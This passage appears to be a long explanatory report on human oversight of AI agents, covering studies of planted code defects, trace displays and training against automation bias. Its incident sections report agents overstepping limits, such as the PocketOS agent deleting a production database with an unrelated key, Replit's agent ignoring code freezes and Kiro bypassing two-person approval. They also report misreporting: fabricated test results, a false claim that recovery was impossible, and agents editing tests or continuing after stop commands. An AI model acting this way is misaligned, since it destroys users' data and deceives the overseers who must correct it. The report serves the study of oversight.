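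A coding background made only a small difference to success. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success in 34%, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. Rates of at least partial success were almost equal, at 89% and 88%. But occupation is only a rough guide to coding skill, and Claude could infer it in only about 70% of sessions. The two groups may also build different things, and a lawyer's script for finding missing contract clauses has fewer ways to fail than a public payment system.

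People who are more familiar with agents clearly have different habits, but it is uncertain whether familiarity helps them notice when an agent has gone off track. A supervisor could learn from experience to look for edited tests, distrust a confident report or restart after several failed corrections. The June comparison doesn't adjust for how long people had used Claude Code, so some of the apparent benefit of task knowledge may come from familiarity with the tool. Frequent users may have learned to write the precise instructions that lead to a high expertise rating.

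Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic's hiring managers now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise. This shows what one employer believes it needs, and "judgement" could cover any mixture of the three kinds of knowledge. Coding knowledge may still matter for supervision, because the agent makes most of the decisions about how to write the code. A user who understands the task perfectly and gets what looks like the right result can still miss a mistake in those decisions.

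## Do people find errors when they look?

Session logs show only the errors that somebody noticed. A controlled study can also count the ones people miss, because the researchers know in advance where the errors are. Two sets of studies from 2026 took this approach with people supervising agents. In one set, programmers checked code an agent had written, and in the other, employees of a large technology company checked answers an agent had found on the web.

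### Six functions with planted defects

*Looks Fine to Me* began with interviews of 12 people who regularly use generative AI. They checked its work less when the task mattered little, when they were in a hurry, or when it had done well for a while. Some did this deliberately, while others realised it only later, like the person who found that an article cited by the AI did not exist. One participant said that even a long exchange can involve little thought if the user mostly types "yes", "no" or a request to fix whatever didn't work. Because activity is therefore a poor measure of how well people supervise, the researchers designed an experiment that also recorded whether people's checks could have revealed an error.

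In that experiment, 36 people aged 19 to 35 each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions, for jobs such as totalling members' bills or merging class times. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. Each function had to pass a set of automated checks before they could hand it in, and the instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality. Two of the agent's six functions were correct, two contained a silent defect that passed the checks, and two visibly failed the checks and came with a comment that exposed the problem.

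Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate varied enormously between functions.

| What the function should do | Silent defect | Input that exposes it | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times in each room | Also merges classes that are back to back | A class that starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Lists each member in only one class | A member who attended two classes | 3 of 12 |
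| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | Two readings for one machine, with the newer one listed second | 4 of 12 |
| Build a waiting list without duplicates | Keeps the first request in the file instead of the earliest | A member's earlier request that appears later in the file | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags, ignoring capital letters | Separates them again while sorting | "HIIT" and "hiit" | 6 of 12 |
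| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

A likely reason for the spread is that some of these inputs come to mind more easily than others. Anyone testing a billing function will probably think of refunds, since the function has to handle them. A person testing the class times will naturally try two classes that overlap and two that don't, but may never try two where one starts exactly when the other ends.

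Participants who rated themselves advanced in Python fixed 57% of their silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for beginners, although there were only seven people in the advanced group and six beginners. People who often delegated long tasks to AI were not measurably better at finding the defects than people who rarely did.

### Where the checking went wrong

Participants rarely failed for lack of checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did something beyond the required checks. To find out why so many defects survived, the researchers traced what each person typed, ran and asked. The 43 unfixed defects divide as follows:

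| How the defect survived | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| The participant made only generic checks | 23 |
| The participant tested for a different problem | 5 |
| The participant produced revealing output but misread it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

A generic check is one that a person could apply to any code without knowing what the code is for, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. One participant assumed the solution was correct because the test cases and the required checks had both passed.

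Asking the agent may not reveal an error, because a model that misread a requirement once may well misread it again. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten coding agents built software features in stages, with each stage building on the agent's own earlier code. In about 95% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Nobody had told the agents that anything was wrong, so a pointed question about one requirement might work better than this result suggests.

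In five tasks, participants considered what could go wrong with the particular function but picked the wrong risk. Their tests were sensible but could not have exposed the actual fault. In another five, the evidence was on the screen, but the participant didn't see what it meant. This can happen when someone runs a test without first working out what the answer should be, and so takes a plausible number to be correct.

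Participants failed to notice the defect in 39 of the 71 tasks, and noticed it but failed to diagnose or correct it in only four. In the 35 tasks where they produced evidence that revealed the defect, they recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed the defect in two other tasks by reading and editing the code. The main difficulty seems to have been thinking of the right test.

But some participants may have suspected the fault before they ran the test that exposed it. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked ten programmers to think aloud while judging assertions, which are lines of code stating a condition that a function's result must meet. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be wrong, they worked through an example that would break it, and in 14 of those 18 they did so to confirm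 a suspicion they already had. If the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* worked the same way, teaching people to write better tests would help less than one would expect from the numbers, because people would first need to suspect a fault.

### A check that can tell the difference

The billing function shows why one sensible test can be useless and another decisive. It should add up approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The faulty version ignores refunds as well. The amounts here are invented:

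| Test | Correct function | Faulty function |
|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of 40 and a cancelled charge of 25 | 40 | 40 |
| An approved charge of 40 and a refund of 40 | 0 | 40 |

The supervisor can't tell from the first test which version they have, because both return 40. The test still looks thorough because it covers a special case in the requirements. The second test is diagnostic, meaning its result differs between a correct function and a faulty one, and it takes no longer to run.

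A little probability makes this precise. Let p be the chance that the code is faulty before the test, and a the chance that faulty code passes it. If correct code always passes, the chance that the code is still faulty after a pass is

pa / (pa + 1 − p).

Suppose p is 30% and the missing refunds are the only possible fault. Faulty code always passes the first test, so a is 1 and the chance of a fault stays at 30%, however many times the supervisor repeats the test. If the code passes the second test, the chance falls to zero, because a is 0 when faulty code never passes. Most real tests are in between. If half of all faulty versions would pass a set of tests, then passing it lowers the chance of a fault from 30% to about 18%.

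The supervisor doesn't know in advance what the fault is, so they need a method for choosing a diagnostic test. One option is to take each requirement in turn and ask how a program that got it wrong would behave differently. A participant in the experiment noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tried an input that did, and found the fault in the tags function.

A supervisor can also break the code on purpose. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) describes flipping a "less than" sign to "greater than" and checking that at least one test then fails. The faulty class-times function merges two classes if the second starts at or before the end of the first. Suppose a supervisor changes "at or before" to "before" and every test still passes. The tests don't distinguish the two versions, so the supervisor has to ask which one handles back-to-back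 classes correctly. The method isn't foolproof, because no test can fail if a change makes no difference to what the program does.

Agents write many tests that can hardly fail. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 changes that five coding agents made to test files between December 2024 and July 2025. In 80.2% of them, the added code checked the program's output weakly or not at all. A test with no such check passes as long as the program doesn't crash. The 80.2% figure somewhat overstates the problem, since a small addition may rely on checks already in the file. In newly created test files, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Even a strong check only compares the output with what the agent expected, and the invoicing agent's edited test would have counted as strong.

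### Confidence, effort and attention

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their function met every requirement. They gave a 4 or 5 to 34 of the 43 functions with unfixed silent defects (79%). In the first half of the experiment, confidence averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. The researchers then showed participants how their functions had done, including their mistakes, but confidence fell only slightly in the second half, to 4.22 and 3.94.

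Kaufman and colleagues found the same gap in a larger group. They asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, half of them correct. The programmers caught only 49% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly rejected 26% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of only about 0.6. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds. Written explanations of the assertions didn't improve accuracy. Incomplete explanations raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25, though people judged less accurately with them than with exact explanations.

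*Looks Fine to Me* found that experienced programmers did better, but this study found no sign of that. The small number of advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that experience helps people devise tests, which mattered more when they had an editor and a running program than when they answered an online questionnaire.

People's sense of how thoroughly they had checked was a better guide to whether they had fixed a defect than their confidence was. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. The rating was informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, since some people call everything thorough. Participants also gave the rating after the task, so finding a defect may itself have made them feel thorough.

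Participants who fixed a silent defect took 10.8 minutes on average, while those who missed one took 5.8. Part of the difference is repair time. But participants in the study by Kaufman and colleagues had nothing to repair, and they still took longer to reject a wrong assertion (123 seconds) than to accept one by mistake (97 seconds). People may slow down because something looks odd, so these results don't prove that people would find more errors just by taking longer.

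The researchers also recorded participants' eye movements with smart glasses, and their heart rate and breathing with a watch. None of these measures reliably distinguished the people who found a defect from those who missed it. Successful participants seemed to shift their gaze less often, with 147 fixations a minute against 167, but the pattern reversed among the 16 who had fixed one defect and missed another. Heart rate and breathing did not differ reliably even between correct and faulty functions.

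Participants spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed a silent defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. People may use these pauses to read and think, so an employer who judged supervisors by visible activity could favour the wrong ones.

A visible failure may make people more attentive, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct function came in between. This would fit the 1993 simulator experiment, in which a consistent routine made people monitor less well, but the 11 cases came from only six people.

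### What different trace displays do

A supervisor who returns to a finished run usually starts with the agent's report, which leaves out most of what happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared reports with action logs in public coding sessions and found that a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Many of the missing actions are routine, such as opening a file, and don't need to be listed. But a supervisor who wants to know whether the agent skipped something has to read the log.

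Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how well people can use a record of an agent's work. They ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an interface for agents that operate a web browser. Its standard display shows the agent's plan, a description of every action, a summary of each group of actions, screenshots and, at the end, a final answer.

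In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The agent and its supervisor got one of nine pizza orders wrong, and five of ten recipe lists. The third task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of twelve answers were wrong. In six of these runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

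The second study tested three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. A *citation* display gave a short written justification with links to screenshots. A *specification* listed the requirements for the answer and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a museum membership didn't need to cover guests. The full trace remained available in each case.

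| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

These figures are only suggestive, because each display came with different tasks and each percentage for wrong answers is based on 23 judgements. The participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this, because it might show that the agent opened the right website, looked up a price and multiplied it by four. Those steps are all sensible, but the answer is wrong if the agent read the price for the wrong age group.

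For the third study, the researchers added requirements and assumptions to the standard trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown, and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the standard display for four and the redesign for the other four.

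| | Standard display | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence (1–7), all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The redesign made people faster at finding errors and more confident, but hardly more accurate. Accuracy differed by two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, but rejected two right answers with the standard display and none with the redesign.

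The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, so their doubt could have prompted them to look again. That difference disappeared with the redesign, probably because its green ticks were based on the agent's trace. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a tick, which made the agent's own claim look like the result of an inspection.

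A larger experiment found a similar effect with written explanations. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked 162 members of the public to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. Of these facts, 30% were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation written by a language model. Compared with the full article, the explanation cut the average time for a correct judgement from 46 seconds to 25 and raised the share of answers people accepted from 71.5% to 86.5%. Confidence was the same in all three groups.

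These averages imply that people caught roughly 74% of the wrong answers with the full article and 40% with the explanation, and wrongly flagged about 9% and 2% of the right answers. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, is between 1.8 and 2.0 for all three groups. So the explanation seems to have made people readier to accept an answer without much changing how well they could judge it. The group with the paragraphs was also quick, at 33 seconds, and caught about 81% of the wrong answers, perhaps because the paragraphs gave evidence without recommending an answer.

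Better displays help people find out what an agent did. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants answered questions about an agent's activities, outputs and use of time. Their accuracy rose from 80% with an existing dashboard to 93% with a new display. The answers to such questions are in the trace, but whether the agent's result is right often depends on information outside the trace, such as a page the agent never opened.

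When people get involved may matter more than the display. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four oversight strategies. The agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but once a problematic action was visible, the choice of strategy had less effect on whether people corrected it.

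### From the laboratory to a supervisor's own project

The 39% in *Looks Fine to Me* is a rough figure. The plausible range would be about 29% to 51% if the 71 tasks were independent, but they weren't, because nearly everyone did two. A different choice of six defects could also have produced a much higher or lower rate. The comparison by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues is weaker still because it included only 12 people. Its 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain. The only main result whose interval excludes zero is the increase in confidence after accepting a wrong answer, and that interval barely excludes it.

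Several features of these experiments probably made errors easier to find than in ordinary work. Two-thirds of the functions and half of the agent's answers in the third Magentic-UI study were faulty at first, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. The programmers also had a complete list of requirements and a warning that the automated checks were limited. One programmer suspected a trap after seeing their first results and checked more carefully. The programmers fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, although they aimed their checks better rather than checking more often.

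The code was also short. By comparison, a typical stage in *FeatureArc*, which takes its tasks from the histories of real projects, changes 426 lines of source code. Longer work does not seem to make people more watchful. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), over 100 developers worked with a coding agent for around five hours, and 94% failed to detect its deliberate sabotage.

Other differences favour real supervisors. Participants had no stake in the imaginary members' bills, and one admitted to trying less hard because the tasks felt unimportant. Someone who has run a billing system for years knows which cases cause trouble and hears from customers when a refund goes missing. They can also return to the work the next day, while participants in the third Magentic-UI study had about five minutes per answer. Those participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which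 may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

Laboratory studies also need tasks with a known right answer, but a supervisor's own task may not have one yet. In the first Magentic-UI study, three participants noticed that the aquarium charged different prices on different days. One wanted the agent to use the average, another the highest price, and the third only weekend prices.

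## Incidents where noticing was not enough

An agent with access to a live system can do damage before its supervisor has read what it is doing, or carry on after the supervisor objects. Both happened in two much-discussed incidents in which a coding agent deleted a company's database. Laboratory studies don't carry this risk, because a wrong answer does no harm while the participant decides whether to trust it.

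### PocketOS, April 2026

Jer Crane's company PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depended on.

As Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes, when it ran into mismatched login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting provider Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an API token, a digital key that lets one program send commands to another, and the agent found one in a file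 unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created that token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday afternoon | The agent sends Railway a single deletion request, and within nine seconds the live database and the backups stored with it are gone |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive publicly on X |
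| Saturday | People arrive to collect rental cars, but the businesses have no record of them. Crane helps rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, starting from a three-month-old backup |
| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Railway still can't tell Crane whether it can recover the data |
| Sunday | Crane announces that Railway has restored the data |

Once its chief executive and Crane were in contact, Railway took only 30 minutes to recover the data, Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The restoration was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware.

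Crane had given the agent written rules never to guess and not to run destructive commands unless the user requested them, according to ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, for which he reviewed his rules file and session log. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so it has a commercial interest in the lesson it draws, but its description of the rules is consistent with Crane's own account.

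The best available cue was the agent's search for a key outside its task. According to *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from the British accountancy body ICAEW, Crane was monitoring the agent at the time but could do nothing. His post gives no times for the steps before the deletion, so the cue may have been visible for longer than nine seconds. A person reading 250 words a minute would read about 37 words in nine seconds. Stopping the agent after the request reached Railway would probably have made no difference, because Railway's system carried out such requests immediately.

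The agent explained itself only when Crane asked. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. If it did act on that guess, it was improvising confidently, but it didn't state the guess beforehand, so Crane couldn't have checked it. ServiceNow warns that an explanation written afterwards may have no causal connection to what happened.

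Railway's account differs from Crane's on two points. Crane wrote that Railway's keys could not be restricted to particular jobs. In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower keys existed but that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also believed his only usable backup was three months old. Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site, but the deletion made the backups look unavailable on his screen.

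The same deletion through Railway's web dashboard would have taken effect only after 48 hours, and Crane could have cancelled it before then. He raised the alarm within 10 minutes, which would have left plenty of time. Railway has since added the delay to the route the agent used.

### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent on the coding platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and the agent had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them (SFist, 2025). The agent still deleted the live database, affecting records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

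Lemkin had seen signs of trouble for days. In an 18 July post, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, he wrote that he had got up early the day before, excited to return to Replit "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". By the end of that day, he and the agent had greatly improved the application's core pages, and then the agent deleted the database. Tom's Hardware reports that he had already complained of unauthorised changes, overwritten code and invented data. He still seemed positive at the end of the eighth day, partly because the agent wrote well and responded usefully to his ideas. He discovered the deletion on the ninth day.

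These accounts date events by the day, so they don't establish how long the deletion took or whether Lemkin could have interrupted it. But he had days to act on the earlier cue. The agent was plainly ignoring instructions. That alone is a poor predictor of disaster, since violated constraints were the most common breakdown in the 20,574 recorded sessions and few breakdowns there did lasting damage. Still, the ignored freezes showed that the agent might ignore another. Lemkin repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports. Cutting off the agent's access to the live database would have been safer than repeating the instruction.

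The agent then made the incident worse with false reports. It fabricated test results and data, and it told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. The Stack notes that he seemed to believe this, although Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. Fortune reports that Lemkin eventually recovered the data manually.

Both founders at first had reason to think they had permanently lost data that turned out to be recoverable. After a deletion, a supervisor therefore needs to check the provider's documentation and contact its staff, whatever the agent says or the screen shows. Stopping the agent first is also sensible, because further repair attempts could overwrite something the recovery depends on.

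### What 695 incidents can tell us

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues classified 695 incidents, including these two. They started with 3,754 records in two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They searched for 98 agent products by name, for records tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After they removed duplicates, 950 candidates remained. They then checked the source reports and excluded 255 records that involved no deployed agent, no actual failure, or no breakdown between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

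The researchers checked 280 of the remaining records to see what the search had missed and found 23 that qualified. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 incidents, about a quarter of all those that belonged in the study. All 23 fit the existing categories.

Two researchers developed the categories from 200 of the incidents and revised them more than 16 times, ending with 12 kinds of failure. They tested the categories by independently coding 139 incidents. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the categories. An incident can belong to several categories, so the category counts can't be added together.

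The researchers also rated autonomy. It was low if a person was involved in each of the system's contributions, as in a chatbot conversation, and high if the system acted by itself between points of human involvement. Only 242 of the 695 incidents had high autonomy, and these most resemble the work of coding agents. Three categories bear directly on noticing and stopping a failure:

| Kind of failure | All incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
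|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| The failure was visible, but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop the system or hand control to a person, and failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |

An agent from the company Lovable wrote an access check backwards, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones, and the error went undetected. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. Someone could have caught the flaw by trying to open a protected page without logging in. The 152 incidents include only errors that somebody eventually found, so they give little indication of how many remain hidden.

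PocketOS is one of the 60 cases in which people had no meaningful chance to intervene. These cases make up 22% of the high-autonomy incidents but only about 1% of the low-autonomy ones. This is consistent with agents leaving people less time to react, but Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from such differences. The high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so they also involve different products and reporting.

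More importantly, incidents usually become public because they are severe. If Crane had stopped the agent while it was looking for a key, he would have had little reason to post about it, and the incident would probably never have entered a repository. The collection therefore can't show how often supervisors step in successfully, and we can't calculate a failure rate from the 42 failed interventions without knowing the total number of attempts.

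Wang and colleagues' figure of "25/42" is also easy to misread, because it appears beside a statement that, in low-autonomy incidents, the system most often continued or escalated after the user pushed back. The 25 are all the low-autonomy incidents in the category, and the other 17 had high autonomy. The researchers don't report how many of the 42 involved the system continuing after an objection.

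### When the agent continues after an objection

Many low-autonomy cases involve chatbots. Users of the companion app Replika, for example, reported that its sexual advances continued after they rejected them. Each further step an agent takes can also change something outside the conversation. For example, an Australian telecommunications company's software bot kept sending technicians on unnecessary visits while staff were trying to stop it.

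In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, saw the agent OpenClaw begin deleting the emails in her inbox, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and shut the agent down, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, according to Wang and colleagues.

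Yue had first tested the agent on a dummy inbox. According to ICAEW, she later explained that the real inbox was so large that the agent lost her original instruction. If so, this was a case of context drift, and the small test could not have revealed it. Yue noticed the problem and decided to stop the agent while it was still deleting emails, but she could not do so from her phone.

A typed objection only gives the model more text to process, whereas ending the program stops the agent from taking any more steps. Even then, another company's server may carry out a request it has already received.

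Crane describes a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" in December 2025. The agent acknowledged the instruction and immediately ran more commands, which a Cursor employee attributed to a critical bug. Because an agent can acknowledge an instruction to stop and still keep going, a supervisor has to check that no new actions are appearing. Before a long run, the supervisor should also find out how to end the program from wherever they will be.

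### Slow failures and fast actions

How much noticing can help depends on how long a warning lasts before the harm. Suppose the warning is visible for w minutes and the supervisor looks at the run every T minutes. If the warning starts at a random moment, the chance that the supervisor looks in time is

w/T,

or 1 if w is larger than T. With a nine-second warning and a look every ten minutes, the chance is 1.5%. Even this is an upper limit on the chance of preventing the harm, because the supervisor must still recognise the problem, decide to act and have a control that works.

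Failures that build up over many steps give a supervisor much more time to step in. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers persuaded it to cut its prices, eventually to zero, and to give away stock until the business went broke. A supervisor might reasonably have ignored one free snack, but a weekly check of the prices would have revealed the pattern. There are also repeated cues when an agent goes in circles or keeps expanding the scope of its work, and stopping it halfway can prevent much of the damage.

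A single fast action, such as a deletion or a payment, may do all its harm before the supervisor can respond. At one financial services company, someone used a request that looked like routine administration to make an agent export 45,000 customer records. The export required no approval, and the log recorded it only after the data had left. A supervisor who read the log more carefully would still have been too late, so protection had to come from limits set in advance.

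The Replit incident combines the two patterns, because the agent ignored instructions for days before the deletion. A supervisor who notices a slow failure may be able to limit the damage from a later fast one by restricting what the agent can do. Written rules are weak restrictions, since everything else in the text the model is given also affects whether it follows them. Approval prompts are little better if people approve dangerous commands as readily as Anthropic's paid testers did.

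Stronger limits work even if the agent disobeys and nobody is paying attention at the critical moment. If PocketOS's key had worked only for web addresses, the deletion request would have failed. If deletions had been delayed by 48 hours, the request would still have been accepted, but Crane would have needed only ordinary attentiveness to notice it in time. Independent backups reduce the harm even if nobody notices in time.

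Such limits can still fail if they cover only some of the agent's routes. Railway had protected its dashboard but not the route that the agent used. In December 2025, according to Wang and colleagues, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve production changes, and an Amazon cloud service in China was down for about 13 hours. According to ICAEW, Amazon disputes that AI was to blame and says a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any tool, which would also be a weakness in the permissions.

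Supervisors of agents with access to live systems therefore need to find out, before the work starts, which keys the agent can reach and what each one allows. Crane had written explicit rules and was watching the agent, but neither precaution could reveal that a key for managing web addresses also allowed the agent to delete his database.

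## Can the skill be taught, and does it fade?

Limits on an agent's access protect against damage that happens too fast for anyone to stop. Supervisors still have to notice slower failures, so it matters whether training makes them better at this and whether long use of AI makes them worse. The closest experiments on training predate language models. A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology had engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life support system.

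### Meeting a failure or hearing about one

In the simulation, automatic controls keep oxygen, pressure and other conditions within range. When a part breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm, identifies the fault and proposes a repair. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. Two small side tasks divide the operator's attention. Participants first spend about four hours learning to find and repair faults without the aid, so they know how to tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one.

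*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports the group's first training experiment. The researchers told all the trainees that the diagnostic aid might fail, but only half of them received false diagnoses from it during practice. Those trainees later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned. They did not look at the system any more often while the aid was reporting no fault.

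Bahner and colleagues then tried the reverse with 23 students. For half of them, the aid missed two of ten faults during practice, and an experimenter told them how many faults they had caught. The other half practised with a perfect aid and a warning. In the test, the aid missed two faults and misdiagnosed a third.

| Failure in the test | Warning only | Practice with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
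| First missed alarm | 80% overlooked the fault | 18% overlooked it |
| Second missed alarm | 22% overlooked the fault | 18% overlooked it |
| Wrong diagnosis | About 74% followed it | About 74% followed it |

The groups are tiny (18% is two people out of 11), but the difference at the first missed alarm is large. By the second, it had almost vanished, because the warned group had learned nearly as much from one real failure as the others had from training. Neither the failure nor the training helped anyone when the diagnosis was wrong. People had learned to distrust the alarm but still trusted the diagnosis, although both came from the same aid.

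If supervisors of agents learn in the same way, practice at spotting invented facts may not lead them to look for edits outside the project. A course would then have to cover each kind of failure separately: circling, ignored instructions, false reports and silent defects.

In a larger experiment, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010, *Misuse of automation*) tested whether seeing an aid give one wrong diagnosis makes people less likely to follow the next. They warned all 88 participants to cross-check every diagnosis. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. Everyone then received a series of correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Nine of the 44 people who had not seen an earlier error followed this last diagnosis (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had (5%).

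That comparison rests on 11 errors, and most of the gap comes from the shorter sessions. After five correct diagnoses, the counts were six and zero out of 22. After twenty, they were three and two. The protection may wear off within a couple of hours, but the numbers are too small to be sure. The effect on checking lasted to the end of the longer sessions, where people who had met a failure opened 97% of the readings they needed, against 92% for the others.

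Of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the readings needed to reject it, but four of those five seem to have taken in little of what they saw. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A rule such as "always open the log" would not have helped them.

### Why a warning is weaker

Everyone in these experiments had heard the warning, so the difference came from experience. One explanation is that skipping a check usually saves effort and does no harm, which reinforces the habit until a failure interrupts it. Reichenbach and colleagues found that trust fell sharply after a single wrong diagnosis. It recovered slowly over the next ten correct ones but didn't reach the level of people who had experienced no failure.

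Some of this is reasonable learning. A simple way to estimate a failure rate from f failures in n cases is

(f + 1) / (n + 2).

After ten good results, a trainee's estimate of the failure rate is 1/12, or about 8%. After ten results with two failures, it is 3/12, or 25%. A hundred further good results bring the two estimates down to about 0.9% and 2.7%. By then the exercise has lost most of its effect, even though the trainee has forgotten nothing, which is an argument for repeating it from time to time.

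The method depends on people learning that they have encountered a failure. In the simulator, the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair, and Bahner and colleagues also had an experimenter give feedback. A silent defect in an agent's work gives no such signal, so someone has to plant the failure and then reveal it.

Training with planted failures doesn't fully protect people from automation bias, either. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training cannot prevent this bias, and the Berlin results fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate".

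### Better detection or more suspicion?

A trainee who rejected every diagnosis would also avoid following a wrong one. To separate skill from suspicion, a trial can report d′ together with a second number, the criterion, which describes how readily people raise an alarm:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means that a person is reluctant to flag anything, and a negative c means that they flag freely. Here are two invented courses that both raise the hit rate from 60% to 80%:

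| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Accuracy if half the items are bad | Accuracy if 80% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 | 70% | 64% |
| After a course that only raises suspicion | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 | 70% | 76% |
| After a course that improves detection | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% | 80% |

The first course looks like a success on a test made up mostly of bad items, though its graduates are no better at telling good work from bad. In an office where bad runs are rare, they would mainly raise more false alarms.

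The Berlin trainees probably gained some real skill, because they opened more of the readings that show whether a diagnosis is right. Doubt alone makes people more willing to reject any diagnosis (a shift in criterion), while checking relevant evidence can help them tell right diagnoses from wrong ones (a higher d′). A course should therefore teach supervisors where to look as well as tell them to be careful.

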